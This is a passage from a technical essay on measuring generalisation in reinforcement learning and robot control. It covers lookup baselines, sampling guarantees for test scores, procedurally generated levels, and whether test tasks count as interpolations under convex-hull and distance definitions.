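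*HINT-WAM* (2026) reports no sign that its robot model had memorised LIBERO's test placements. The model succeeded on 78.88% of the test placements and on 80.94% of 1,800 random placements, none of which coincided with a test placement. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't memorised the test placements. But both sets could lie close to the demonstrations, in which case a model that copied the nearest demonstration might do equally well on both.

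Similarity alone also doesn't show whether a stored action would work for a new observation. *HeiSD* (2026), which retrieves stored actions to speed up robot models, found that most LIBERO observations had a stored neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.90 (1 is the maximum). Grachev and colleagues and Wang each carried out the stored movements, so their results are much more informative.

The baseline needs a sensible measure of distance. Its success rate fell from 91.7% to 57.2% when Grachev and colleagues compared raw pixels instead of features from a pretrained image network. A good measure has to ignore shadows and respond to the position of the cup. A system that learns such a measure has learned to recognise situations in a general way, even if every movement it makes is a stored one, which complicates the contrast between lookup and generalisation.

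Grachev and colleagues also tested all the systems on 420 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to things like the camera angle, the wording and the layout. Their lookup lost 9.3 points, less than any of the trained models, one of which fell from 90.6% to 25.7%. Many such changes alter what the robot sees or reads but not the movement it should make, so a stored movement remains correct if the program can find it. *MILES* (2024) also reused stored movements, with some success on new objects. Its robot had learned to throw markers into five bins, and for two new bins it replayed the final movements for whichever old bin looked most similar. It succeeded in 8 of 10 throws at one new bin and 6 of 10 at the other.

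Some trained networks may behave like the baseline. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup in different positions. When they placed the cup between those positions, the network closely reproduced one of the four nearest movements instead of blending them. They measured how similar the movements were, not how well they worked, and caution that all their experiments used small datasets. Wang saw a related pattern in another diffusion policy. In 94% of 160 cases, its movement was closer to a stored movement than the correct movement was. However, Wang points out that a network that merely smooths over its training data could produce the same pattern.

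A system that beats the baseline may still depend on being close to its training tasks, because it can combine or adjust several nearby solutions. On 200 fresh cube positions in ALOHA, replaying the most similar stored snippets of movement succeeded about 55% of the time, and Wang's blend-and-correct policy succeeded 69% of the time. ACT, a more conventional neural network trained on 50 demonstrations, succeeded on 87% of another 600 fresh positions. Outside the 20-centimetre square that the demonstrations covered, Wang's policy succeeded at 2 of 338 positions and ACT at 4.

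## What a score on fresh draws measures

ACT's 87% on 600 fresh cube positions is an average over one random sample, and another 600 positions would have given a slightly different figure. Both samples estimate the same quantity, the network's average success over all the positions that the simulator can produce. For a controller π and a task distribution p, this *expected performance* is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p}\,[J(\pi, t)]$$

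where J(π, t) is the controller's expected score on task t, as before.

### The sampling guarantee

Suppose a researcher finishes training the arm, draws m test goals from p and averages the scores. Nothing about the trained arm depends on which goals come up, so its score on each of them has expectation J(π), and so does the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J(\pi, t'_j)\right] = J(\pi)$$

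The test score is therefore an unbiased estimate of expected performance. This is true even of a test with a single goal, but more goals make the estimate less erratic. For success rates, Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the error. If q is the true success rate over the whole distribution and q̂ is the rate in the test, then

$$P(|\hat q - q| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence:

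$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2m}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{m}}$$

| Test tasks | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | ±0.39 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 600 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 |

With 12 test tasks, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 89%. This range covers the worst case, and the usual error is smaller when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if the true rate is 95%, the rate measured on 1,000 test tasks will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of it.

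The formula doesn't include the number of task parameters, so a thousand fresh draws give the same ±0.04 for a goal in a square as for a task with a hundred parameters, even though the nearest training task may be very close in the first case and far away in the second. The formula also holds for any controller. If the arm's table with the nearest-row rule reaches 950 of 1,000 fresh goals, the researcher can be as confident of its success rate over the square as with a controller that had learned the geometry of the arm's joints. The guarantee therefore gives solid support to the argument from novelty on how often the controller succeeds, but it doesn't settle the argument from location, which is about how the controller succeeds.

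The test tasks have to be independent random draws. The GoalCycle3D team picked its 12 probe layouts by hand, so strictly speaking even the ±0.39 doesn't apply to them. Running 1,000 trials on the same 12 layouts would give a precise success rate for those layouts but hardly any more information about other layouts.

An average can also hide a rare failure. Suppose the arm fails at every goal in a 3-centimetre square in one corner of the table. The square covers 0.09% of the area, so there is a 41% chance that 1,000 fresh goals all miss it and the arm gets a perfect score. In general, m successes out of m are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/m. A failure this rare hardly affects the average, but it would matter a lot to someone who always keeps their cup in that corner.

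### Choosing a model on the test tasks

The guarantee fails if the researcher uses the test tasks to decide which controller to report. Suppose they save 20 versions of the controller during training, test all of them on the same 100 goals and publish the best score. If every version has a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, each individual score is an unbiased estimate of that rate, but the best of the 20 scores will average about 59% through luck alone.

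If the researcher fixes all k versions before looking at any results, a wider margin covers every one of them at once:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2m}}$$

With 100 goals, the margin grows from 0.14 for one version to 0.18 for 20. Even for 1,000 versions tested on 1,000 goals, the margin is about 0.07, so picking the best version from a fixed list reduces the score's reliability fairly little.

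It's worse to adjust the reward or the network after seeing the scores and then test again on the same goals. The later versions then depend on the test goals, and the formula assumes they don't. After enough rounds, the researcher has tailored the arm to those 100 goals. Whiteson and colleagues feared that designers would similarly tailor an algorithm to a single simulator.

A random generator makes this easy to fix. The researcher can use one set of goals for all the choosing, then draw a new set for the final score. People who work with a fixed collection of photographs or medical records usually can't get another test set so easily.

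### A fixed pool and an unlimited supply

Like the best of 20 scores, the score on the training tasks is unreliable because training selected this controller for doing well on those particular tasks. The arm's exact-match table is the extreme case. When an agent trains on a fixed pool of tasks, testing it on fresh draws is the obvious way to find out how much of its training score depends on having trained on those tasks.

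The situation changes if the generator supplies a new task for every training episode. Let π_k be the controller after k training tasks. The next task, t_{k+1}, is independent of all the earlier ones, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[J(\pi_k, t_{k+1}) \mid t_1, \dots, t_k] = J(\pi_k)$$

This is the same equation as before with m = 1. Each training episode is a test on a fresh draw if it is scored before the agent updates on it. Averaging the last 1,000 training episodes is like testing on 1,000 tasks, except that the controller changes a little between episodes. Cobbe and colleagues relied on this when they used the training score of their unlimited CoinRun agent as a proxy for generalisation.

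A separate test set adds little in this setting, but it's still convenient. With one, the researcher can switch off the random exploratory actions that agents take during training, score only the final controller, and compare several controllers on identical tasks.

The equation also assumes that the levels generated don't depend on how well the agent is doing. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested a method that generates a new level for every episode, harder after a win and easier after a loss, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. In Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems while avoiding falling boulders, the agent scored highly during training. But it stopped winning once the difficulty reached 0.2, so it had practised only on easy levels. On new levels at difficulty 1 it scored 4.86,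 not much better than the 3.71 of an agent that moved at random. An agent trained at difficulty 1 throughout scored 8.32.

A very large fixed pool of tasks is close to an unlimited supply. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 1 million distinct mazes for training and 256 others for testing. One of its set-ups runs for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32. If each item in a batch is a separate maze, the run makes 640,000 draws, so most of the pool would come up once or not at all in this phase. Scores from those first encounters would then be nearly as good as scores on fresh mazes, and there would be far more of them than the 256 test scores, which give a margin of error of about ±0.08.

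Researchers restrict an agent to a small pool of levels, even when the generator can produce billions, mainly to compare learning algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues point out that well-chosen settings may make an agent learn faster on unlimited levels without making it any better at generalising. They therefore trained agents on just 500 CoinRun levels, where overfitting is severe, and tried several ways to reduce the gap between training and test scores. With unlimited levels there would have been no such gap. Penalising large network weights, randomly switching off parts of the network and covering random patches of the image all helped. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these.

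*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also trained its CoinRun agents on 500 levels, and treated an agent trained on unlimited levels as the "gold standard". Kirk and colleagues add that an algorithm with a slightly lower test score but a much smaller gap between training and test scores may be the better choice for a new setting, because it is less likely to perform far worse there than in training.

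### How many training levels agents needed

In 2018 and 2019, several groups measured how performance on new levels depends on the number of training levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio, 2018) used randomly generated mazes. Cobbe and colleagues report that its agents were very good at memorising particular mazes, and that common safeguards such as random starting positions often failed to prevent this. But according to Justesen and colleagues, the study also found that agents could handle new levels of a simple game after training on thousands of levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau likewise found that more training seeds improved generalisation in continuous control.

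Justesen and colleagues used four arcade games whose generators can produce between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty. They tested each agent on 30 generated levels of medium difficulty, 30 at full difficulty and five levels designed by people. In Zelda, the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed. An agent trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but 0.51 out of 6.87 on the generated levels at full difficulty, where random moves scored 0.22. Training on four human-designed levels raised the score at full difficulty to 2.37, and training on a new generated level in every episode raised it to 3.56.

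Generated levels differ in style from human-designed ones as well as being new to the agent, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. But the agent trained on one level also did very badly on the other four human-designed levels, scoring between −0.58 and 0.07.

The same study warned that agents with unlimited levels can overfit to the generator. In Frogs, which involves crossing roads and rivers, an agent won 81% of the generated levels at medium difficulty and 57% at full difficulty, but none of the human-designed levels. With 30 levels per test set, the margins of error on the first two figures are about 25 points, so sampling error can't explain the drop to zero. But in Solarfox, the agent trained at full difficulty did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. In both games, the scores on generated levels were valid estimates only of performance on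 levels from the generator.

The CoinRun experiment isolated the effect of the number of training levels much better. Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, eight on fixed pools of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply. The same generator produced the training and test levels. Each published score was an average over 10,000 episodes, so sampling test levels adds very little error.

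That margin doesn't account for luck in training, since J(π) describes one trained controller, and training again with the same algorithm would produce another. To address this, the whole experiment was repeated five times with new pools of levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agents trained on unlimited levels did best on the test. A different network architecture did better on new levels at every pool size, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the learner as well as the game.

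Cobbe, Schulman and other colleagues then extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents trained for 200 million steps on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small pools badly in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

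In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose as the pool grew beyond a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues had seen this before in a harder version of CoinRun, and found it surprising because supervised learning usually shows the opposite. They attribute this to a natural progression from easy to hard levels in a larger pool, which helps agents learn skills that work across levels.

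This is better evidence of shared skill than the shrinking gap. With 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, an agent averages 2,000 steps per level. If it had to memorise each level separately, a bigger pool would give it less practice on each one, which should lower its training score. But the gap would shrink even for a pure lookup. The arm's table with the nearest-row rule has a gap of about 67 points with 50 training goals and almost none with 1,000, because the goals are closer together.

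### A test with up to 10,000 layouts

A more recent experiment separates the number of layouts from other kinds of variety. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built Banyan, a grid world six cells on a side. The agent must make a goal object by picking up, transforming and combining other objects according to a recipe it isn't shown. A layout is an arrangement of 2 to 10 wall cells.

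They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 layouts, always for 100 million steps, then moved them to 10,000 held-out layouts. Their measure is the success rate at the start of the second phase minus the rate at the end of the first, which is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. Because the agents keep learning in the second phase, only the initial success rate measures how well they perform on layouts they haven't trained on.

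The difference approached zero as the number of training layouts grew, for two quite different learning algorithms. The training budget was the same each time, so extra training can't explain the improvement. The result fits the CoinRun and Procgen curves well and has the same ambiguity. Seth and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a held-out layout could still differ from a training layout by a single wall cell.

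A new layout also leaves much of the problem unchanged. The generator scatters the objects at random in every episode, so even an agent trained on one layout practises with many arrangements of objects. And as Seth and colleagues point out, an agent that has learned the order of the steps in a recipe can reuse it in any layout and needs only new routes between the objects.

The gap doesn't always close this easily. In a version of the task with continuous movement, success dropped by about 95 percentage points with one assignment of objects to the roles in a recipe, and still dropped by about 50 points with 1,000 assignments.

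The gap is a poor substitute for the score. In a further experiment, agents trained on ten task distributions in a row, each with up to 256 layouts and 256 recipe structures. With the most layouts and recipe structures, agents started each new distribution at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one, so the gap was close to zero. But after training on the tenth distribution, they succeeded on only 81% of it, compared with 94% for agents with 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per distribution.

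### The three protocols for seeded generators

Kirk and colleagues sort benchmarks that control tasks only through a seed according to how many tasks the agent may train on. They argue that nothing else can differ in a meaningful way. Testing on a random sample of seeds is just an approximation to testing on all of them, and a seed doesn't let the researcher choose what the task contains. This leaves three kinds of protocol:

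- The agent trains on one task and faces the whole distribution in the test. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that does this, probably because it is so hard.
- The agent trains on a small random set and again faces the whole distribution. Procgen's standard protocol, with 200 training levels, belongs here. A set counts as small if an agent can overfit it and then do badly on the test.
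- The agent trains on the full set of tasks, except for a few held-out seeds that make up the test. This is common in grid worlds such as MiniGrid and MiniHack.

They conclude that a test under the full-set protocol does little "beyond avoiding memorising". They think it mostly measures how well the algorithm optimises.

This judgement seems right about what the held-out seeds contribute. An agent that meets a new task in nearly every episode is tested on new tasks throughout training, and holding out a few seeds only excludes repeats that were already very rare. But the judgement slightly undervalues the score itself. If the generator makes dungeons that differ a lot from one another, an agent that does well in new ones has learned to deal with that variety, which is enough for somebody who only wants an agent for those dungeons.

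Kirk and colleagues partly make this case themselves when they defend the full-set protocol as closer to real use than testing in the training environment. One of their real-world examples is choosing treatments for patients, where each patient is a new task. If future patients come from the same population as the earlier ones, a hospital wants to know the average result over that population, which fresh draws estimate. Another example is a vehicle that trains in some cities and then has to drive in others. Testing it on any number of new seeds from the training cities wouldn't measure how well it drives in the other cities.

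The lack of control over seeds also makes failures hard to diagnose. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes the Procgen generator as a black box. In Leaper, a game about crossing lanes of traffic and water, a researcher can't ask for a level with a given number of lanes, and some levels in "easy" mode are harder than some in "hard" mode. An agent that wins 80% of its test levels might be losing an occasional level of any kind or every level with many lanes. Tan and colleagues rewrote the generator to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, so that a researcher can look up what each level contained. They didn't propose a standard way to test agents with these parameters.

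### Finding where a controller goes wrong

Exposing the parameters helps to identify which tasks an agent fails, but not which part of its behaviour causes the failure. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, try to find that part by examining every state the agent passes through. They object to counting successes because it takes many tests and doesn't indicate what to fix.

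Their method applies to ordered sequences of tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. In one example, a car has to drive around an obstacle, and both its starting point and its goal move one unit to the left from each task to the next. A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to every combination of state and task. It must meet four conditions:

1. The number is never negative in a safe state on a demonstration run.
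2. It falls by at least a fixed amount with every step of a successful demonstration until the car reaches the goal.
3. Its value at the goal of one task is higher than its value at the start of the next.
4. It is negative in every unsafe state.

Together, the conditions require the function's value to fall steadily but not drop below zero before the demonstration reaches its goal. Subramanian and colleagues prove that if such a function exists for a set of demonstrations, every demonstration in the set reaches its goal safely.

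In practice, they train a neural network to approximate the function, using a planner's examples of successful runs and of runs that end in an unsafe state. These examples all come from the first four or five tasks in the sequence. They then let an agent attempt the next 6 or 15 tasks and count the states in which it breaks one of the conditions. Across several simulated cars and robot arms, agents with a lower percentage of violations also solved more of the new tasks.

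Unlike an average score, this gives a better result to a run that goes well until the last few steps than to one that heads the wrong way from the start, even though both count as failures. It also shows where the violations occur, so a researcher can see that the trouble begins, say, just before the obstacle.

However, the violation percentages agree with the success counts partly because every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes often will automatically have a high percentage. The proof covers only the demonstrations, so somebody would also have to check whether the network's values generalise to later tasks. A violation isn't necessarily a mistake either. If the demonstrations all pass the obstacle on the left, the network might count a safe route on the right as a violation.

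The method also doesn't replace the sampling guarantee. Its test tasks are the next ones in a sequence that keeps shifting in one direction, so the results don't estimate expected performance over any fixed distribution. A researcher could try to train a certificate for fresh draws from the arm's square, but would have to drop the condition that links each task to the next, because random goals have no natural order.

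## What it means for a test task to be an interpolation

The argument from location ends with the claim that a high score on fresh draws may show only interpolation. That word can make at least three different claims about a test task:

- The task is in the support of the training distribution, so the generator could have produced it during training.
- The task is in the convex hull of the training tasks. For the arm, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the training goals.
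- The task is close to a training task.

These can come apart. A goal at the very corner of the arm's square is in the support and almost certainly outside the rubber band, but after 1,000 training goals there is probably still one within 5 centimetres of it. If the generator had put goals only on the rim of the square, a goal at the centre would be inside the rubber band, but outside the support and half a metre from anything the arm had practised. (The word has other uses too. Combinatorial interpolation concerns familiar parameter values in new combinations, and statisticians say that a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly.)

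### Every fresh draw is in the support

A fresh draw from the training distribution is in that distribution's support by definition, whatever the controller or its score. This would hold even if the arm had learned the geometry of its own joints, so it can't be evidence that the arm did anything less. It also isn't a flaw in the test, just as a driving test isn't flawed because the candidate had lessons in the same town.

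It does limit the researcher's conclusions to goals in this square.

A task can be in the support of the training distribution and still be unfamiliar. Suppose the generator places each goal in a tray next to the table with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise in the square. The tray is in the support, but there is a 99% chance that an arm trained on 1,000 goals never had one there.

### The chance of landing outside the hull

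Whether a fresh draw is in the hull depends on which training tasks were drawn, so this claim can at least be false. The chance that it falls outside is easiest to calculate with one parameter. The hull of 50 training goals on a line is the interval from the leftmost to the rightmost, and a fresh goal falls outside if it is to the left or right of all of them. All 51 goals are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the leftmost, and likewise the rightmost. The fresh goal therefore has a 2 in 51 chance, or 3.9%, of falling outside. With n training goals, the chance is 2/(n+1).

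The same trick works with any number of parameters. A fresh draw is outside the hull of the n training tasks exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1 tasks. Each of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely to be a corner. So if H is the number of corners,

$$P(\text{outside the hull}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[H_{n+1}]}{n+1}$$

A line segment always has two corners, which gives 2/(n+1) again. Buchta (2021), in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices*, traces this identity to a 1965 paper by Efron. The identity doesn't require the tasks to be uniformly distributed.

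*Conditioning random points by the number of vertices of their convex hull* (2025) quotes a 1963 theorem on the average number of corners in the hull of n uniform random points in a polygon with k sides. The average is about (2k/3) ln n plus a constant, which for the arm's square comes to (8/3) ln n − 0.3. The hull of 51 goals therefore has about 10.2 corners on average, so 20% of fresh goals fall outside the hull of 50 training goals. With 1,000 training goals, 1.8% do.

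With more parameters, the share outside rises quickly. Take ten independent parameters and 50 training tasks. On each parameter, a fresh draw has a 3.9% chance of falling outside the range of values seen in training, so the chance that it does so on at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{51}\right)^{10} \approx 33\%$$

All of these draws are outside the hull. Many of the others are too, because the ten ranges form a ten-dimensional box with 1,024 corners, and the hull excludes those corners.

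If there are no more training tasks than parameters, the hull has no volume, like a flat triangle in a room, and practically every fresh draw falls outside it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) proposes using the hull to judge whether a model has to interpolate or extrapolate, but accepts that the hull is useless for this purpose in this case.

Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that there is a sharp threshold for how many training tasks are needed for their convex hull to fill most of the parameter cube. For d uniform parameters, *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) gives a constant that works out at about 2.14. If the number of training tasks grows more slowly than 2.14ᵈ, the hull's share of the cube shrinks to zero as d increases, and if it grows faster, the hull fills almost the whole cube.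 This result holds in the limit, so it doesn't give a precise figure for ten parameters. Roughly speaking, though, each extra parameter more than doubles the number of training tasks required, and ten extra multiply it by about 2,000. For 100 parameters, 2.14ᵈ is about 10³³, which is more tasks than any simulator will ever produce.

A researcher with a real generator can skip these formulas. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, show that the share of training tasks that are corners of their own hull is a good estimate of the share of fresh draws that will fall outside it. In their illustration, 15 of 100 random points in a rectangle were corners, giving an estimate of 15%, while the true share for that sample was 9%. They prove that, for n tasks in d dimensions, the mean squared error is at most (6d + 7)/n for any distribution.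 For 1,000 goals in a square, the typical error is therefore at most 14 percentage points, and in their simulations the error was well below the bound.

### Above a hundred dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make the best-known use of the hull in this debate, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They wanted to refute the idea that neural networks work well because they interpolate. They count a point as an interpolation if it lies in the hull, and argue that with any realistic amount of data this practically never happens above about 100 dimensions.

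Their main theorem is that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, as d grows a new point is almost certainly outside the hull of the training points if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly inside if there are more. The first half is correct and is all they need, since the threshold is already about 11 trillion points for d = 100.

The second half of their claim is wrong. The 1988 result they cite is about whether *all* the points are corners of their common hull. With somewhat more than 2^(d/2) points, at least one probably lies inside the hull of the rest, but it takes far more points before a typical new point does. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), the number of points needed for the hull to fill a good share of a ball grows faster than exponentially with d. Interpolation in the hull sense is therefore even rarer than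 they claimed, so correcting the error strengthens their case.

They also measured it on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). They varied the number of dimensions by keeping only the central pixels or by shrinking the images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and was already negligible at far fewer dimensions than full-size images have.

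One could object that networks don't work on raw pixels, so Balestriero and colleagues repeated the check on a random selection of the 512 numbers, or features, that a trained network computes for each image. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull.

| Features used | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

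The geometric reason had appeared a year earlier, in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). In high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its surface. For a 100-dimensional ball, over 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. The appendix concludes that generalisation from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the test data come from the training distribution. It applies the same reasoning to whole environments, so if they differ in many ways, a new one will usually lie outside the hull of the old ones.

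Fresh draws from a task with enough parameters aren't interpolations, but this doesn't adequately answer the argument from location, because extrapolating in this sense is no evidence of having learned anything general. On a task with 100 parameters, the arm's nearest-row table would extrapolate on practically every fresh draw while only replaying stored movements.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that membership of the convex hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, and they ask for better definitions. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) likewise criticises the hull test because, in practice, it classifies most points in high dimensions as out-of-distribution. A yes-or-no test also ignores how far a point lies from the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 test images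 lie outside the training hull, but that after a random shuffle of all the pixel values, they lie much farther from the resulting training hull.

### Two parameters and 7,056 pixels

So far, the arm has received its goal as two numbers. Suppose it instead receives an 84-by-84-pixel picture of the table from above, with the goal shown as a white disc on a black background. Averaging two such pictures produces two grey discs rather than one white disc halfway between the two goals.

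A mixture of training pictures can equal a new picture only if one of them shows the disc on exactly the same pixels. Any picture with the disc even one pixel away will lighten a pixel that should be black or darken one that should be white, and because the weights in a mixture can't be negative, no other picture can cancel the error. The disc has 84 × 84 = 7,056 possible positions, so after 1,000 training goals about 13% of fresh goals will produce a picture the arm has already seen, and the other 87% will be outside the hull. When the same goals are represented by their x and y coordinates instead of pictures, 1.8% are outside.

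The generator, the goals and the movements are identical in both cases, so whether a goal is an interpolation in the sense of the hull depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. The number of underlying parameters isn't enough to decide the question either. One of Balestriero and colleagues' artificial datasets had a single parameter, the position along a path that winds through many dimensions, yet the number of training points needed for interpolation grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path passed through. By contrast, when the data filled a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space didn't change that number.

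Whether a test task is an interpolation can depend on the coordinates used to describe it. Suppose the arm's goals all lie on a circle. If the generator describes each goal by its angle, 3.9% of fresh goals fall outside the range of 50 training goals. If it uses x and y, every fresh goal falls outside the training goals' convex hull, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. The risk-extrapolation appendix uses the same example to illustrate high-dimensional data.

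Irrelevant parameters can have the same effect. If the generator gave each of 1,000 tiles on the table a random shade of grey, almost every fresh draw would be outside the hull of the 1,000 training tasks.

The choice of space can also make a failure look mysterious. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to repeat the number it was given. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. This is puzzling on the number line, where 7 lies between 6 and 8, but easier to explain if a network receives numbers as binary digits. Every even number then ends in 0, so every odd number lies outside the hull of the training data, and training never required the network to handle a final 1.

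### Closeness as a predictor

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry in Balestriero and colleagues' paper but thinks they analysed the wrong space. Photographs have thousands of pixels but may vary in far fewer independent ways, and the same could be true of the activity inside a network.

To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot trained simple image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, then learned to compress those neurons' activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and to reconstruct the original activity from them. If the classifier performs as well on the reconstruction as on the original, the compressed version has kept the information needed for classification.

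Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep the accuracy, and the better classifiers needed fewer. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The two papers therefore give opposite answers for the same two datasets because they used different spaces, and each answer is right for its space. Freeborn similarly concludes that most predictions by deep networks are probably extrapolations under the hull definition, but close to interpolations on the lower-dimensional surface where the data lie.

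Even then, whether a test image falls inside the hull depends on how many numbers the compressed version has. When it had 16 instead of 8, the share of test images inside the hull fell to about half, although the images and the classifier hadn't changed.

Bonnasse-Gahot used that even split to examine which test images the classifier got right. Distance to the nearest training image predicted this much better than being inside the hull did. Images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even when they were inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, some distance measures didn't show this pattern, though those networks performed poorly.

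*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a related correlation using a different notion of similarity, in which two images are similar if adjusting the network's weights would affect its output for both in the same way. A network trained on handwritten digits was more accurate on printed digits that were more similar to its training data in this sense.

These results are good evidence that closeness matters more than the hull, but weaker evidence about how the networks classify images. A sloppily written 4 is far from the other 4s and also hard for anyone to read, so a system that had learned exactly what makes a digit a 4 would probably show some of the same pattern.

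A test task inside the hull may also have no training task close to it. With ten features, about nine in ten test images were inside the hull of the training images. MNIST and CIFAR each have 50,000 training images. If 50,000 tasks were spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the median distance from a fresh draw to the nearest task would still be at least 0.3.

Distance also depends on the choice of space, as the pixel comparison on LIBERO showed. This is less of a problem for near-repeats. Estimating them with the coverage formula requires a distance, but whether the solution stored for one task also solves another does not depend on how the tasks are parameterised.

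### When the answer doesn't lie between the neighbours' answers

Even if the test tasks are interpolations, a system that solves them may still have generalised. To conclude that it hasn't, we also need to know that copying or blending the solutions to neighbouring training tasks would be good enough. That is true for the arm in its open square but not for the two buttons that depended on the third decimal of x. It can also be false when the answer never jumps.

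A ball starts at the left of two walls one metre apart and rolls back and forth between them without friction at one metre per second. The task is to place a paddle within 5 centimetres of where the ball will be after t seconds, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 10,000. With 1,000 training tasks, 99.8% of fresh draws fall inside the hull of the training tasks. The nearest training task is typically about 3.5 seconds away, less than a thousandth of the range, but in that time the ball rolls from one wall to the other three or four times.

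Say t is 7,341.3, and the nearest training tasks on either side are 7,338.1 and 7,344.9. The ball ended up 0.1 metres from the left wall in the first and 0.9 metres from it in the second. Copying the position from the nearer task puts the paddle at 0.1, and averaging the two positions, with more weight on the nearer task, puts it at about 0.48, but the ball is at 0.7. Over many fresh draws, either method would succeed about 10% of the time, no better than always leaving the paddle in the middle.

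So a controller that succeeds on 95% of fresh draws must be doing something else. It could be using the rule, which depends on r, the remainder when t is divided by 2. The ball is at r if r is at most 1, and at 2 − r otherwise. When t is 7,341.3, for example, r is 1.3 and the ball is at 0.7.

A task can also be well outside the training region and still fairly easy. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for approximations of very smooth functions, including neural network approximations, on test points beyond the training region. The smoother the function, the further out the approximation remains reliable. The reliable region is larger still in some high-dimensional problems where the function becomes steadily smoother from one coordinate to the next. The ball's position as a function of t has a sharp turn every second, so it lacks the smoothness that would make approximation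 easier, even between training tasks. The difficulty of a new task depends at least as much on how the solution varies as on where the task lies.

A defender of the argument from location could reasonably reply to the ball example that a controller could calculate the remainder and look up the training task with the nearest one. A thousand remainders spread over two seconds leave only tiny gaps, so replaying the stored answer would typically put the paddle within a millimetre of the ball. This controller has no formula for the ball's position, and it is interpolating in the sense of closeness, using remainders instead of times.

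That's true, but that closeness didn't come from the generator, which only drew values of t. Someone or something had to discover that the motion repeats every two seconds, which is most of what there is to learn about the problem. A controller that uses this fact would also work for t = 50,000, far outside the hull. The same applies to the compressed spaces in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments. Two photographs of dogs may have very little in common pixel by pixel, and if they end up close together inside a network, training put them there. It is fair to call the last step interpolation, but that description leaves out the earlier learning, where generalisation may have happened.

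## Experiments that separate stored tasks from a learned rule

The gap between training and test scores can shrink even for a pure lookup, so curves like CoinRun's can't settle whether an agent has learned a rule. It would help to know exactly how a system would answer if it relied on stored tasks and how it would answer if it had learned the rule. Nobody can work this out for most benchmarks, but short formulas give both sets of answers for in-context linear regression, so researchers can check which set a trained network's answers resemble.

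### Learning a linear function from a prompt

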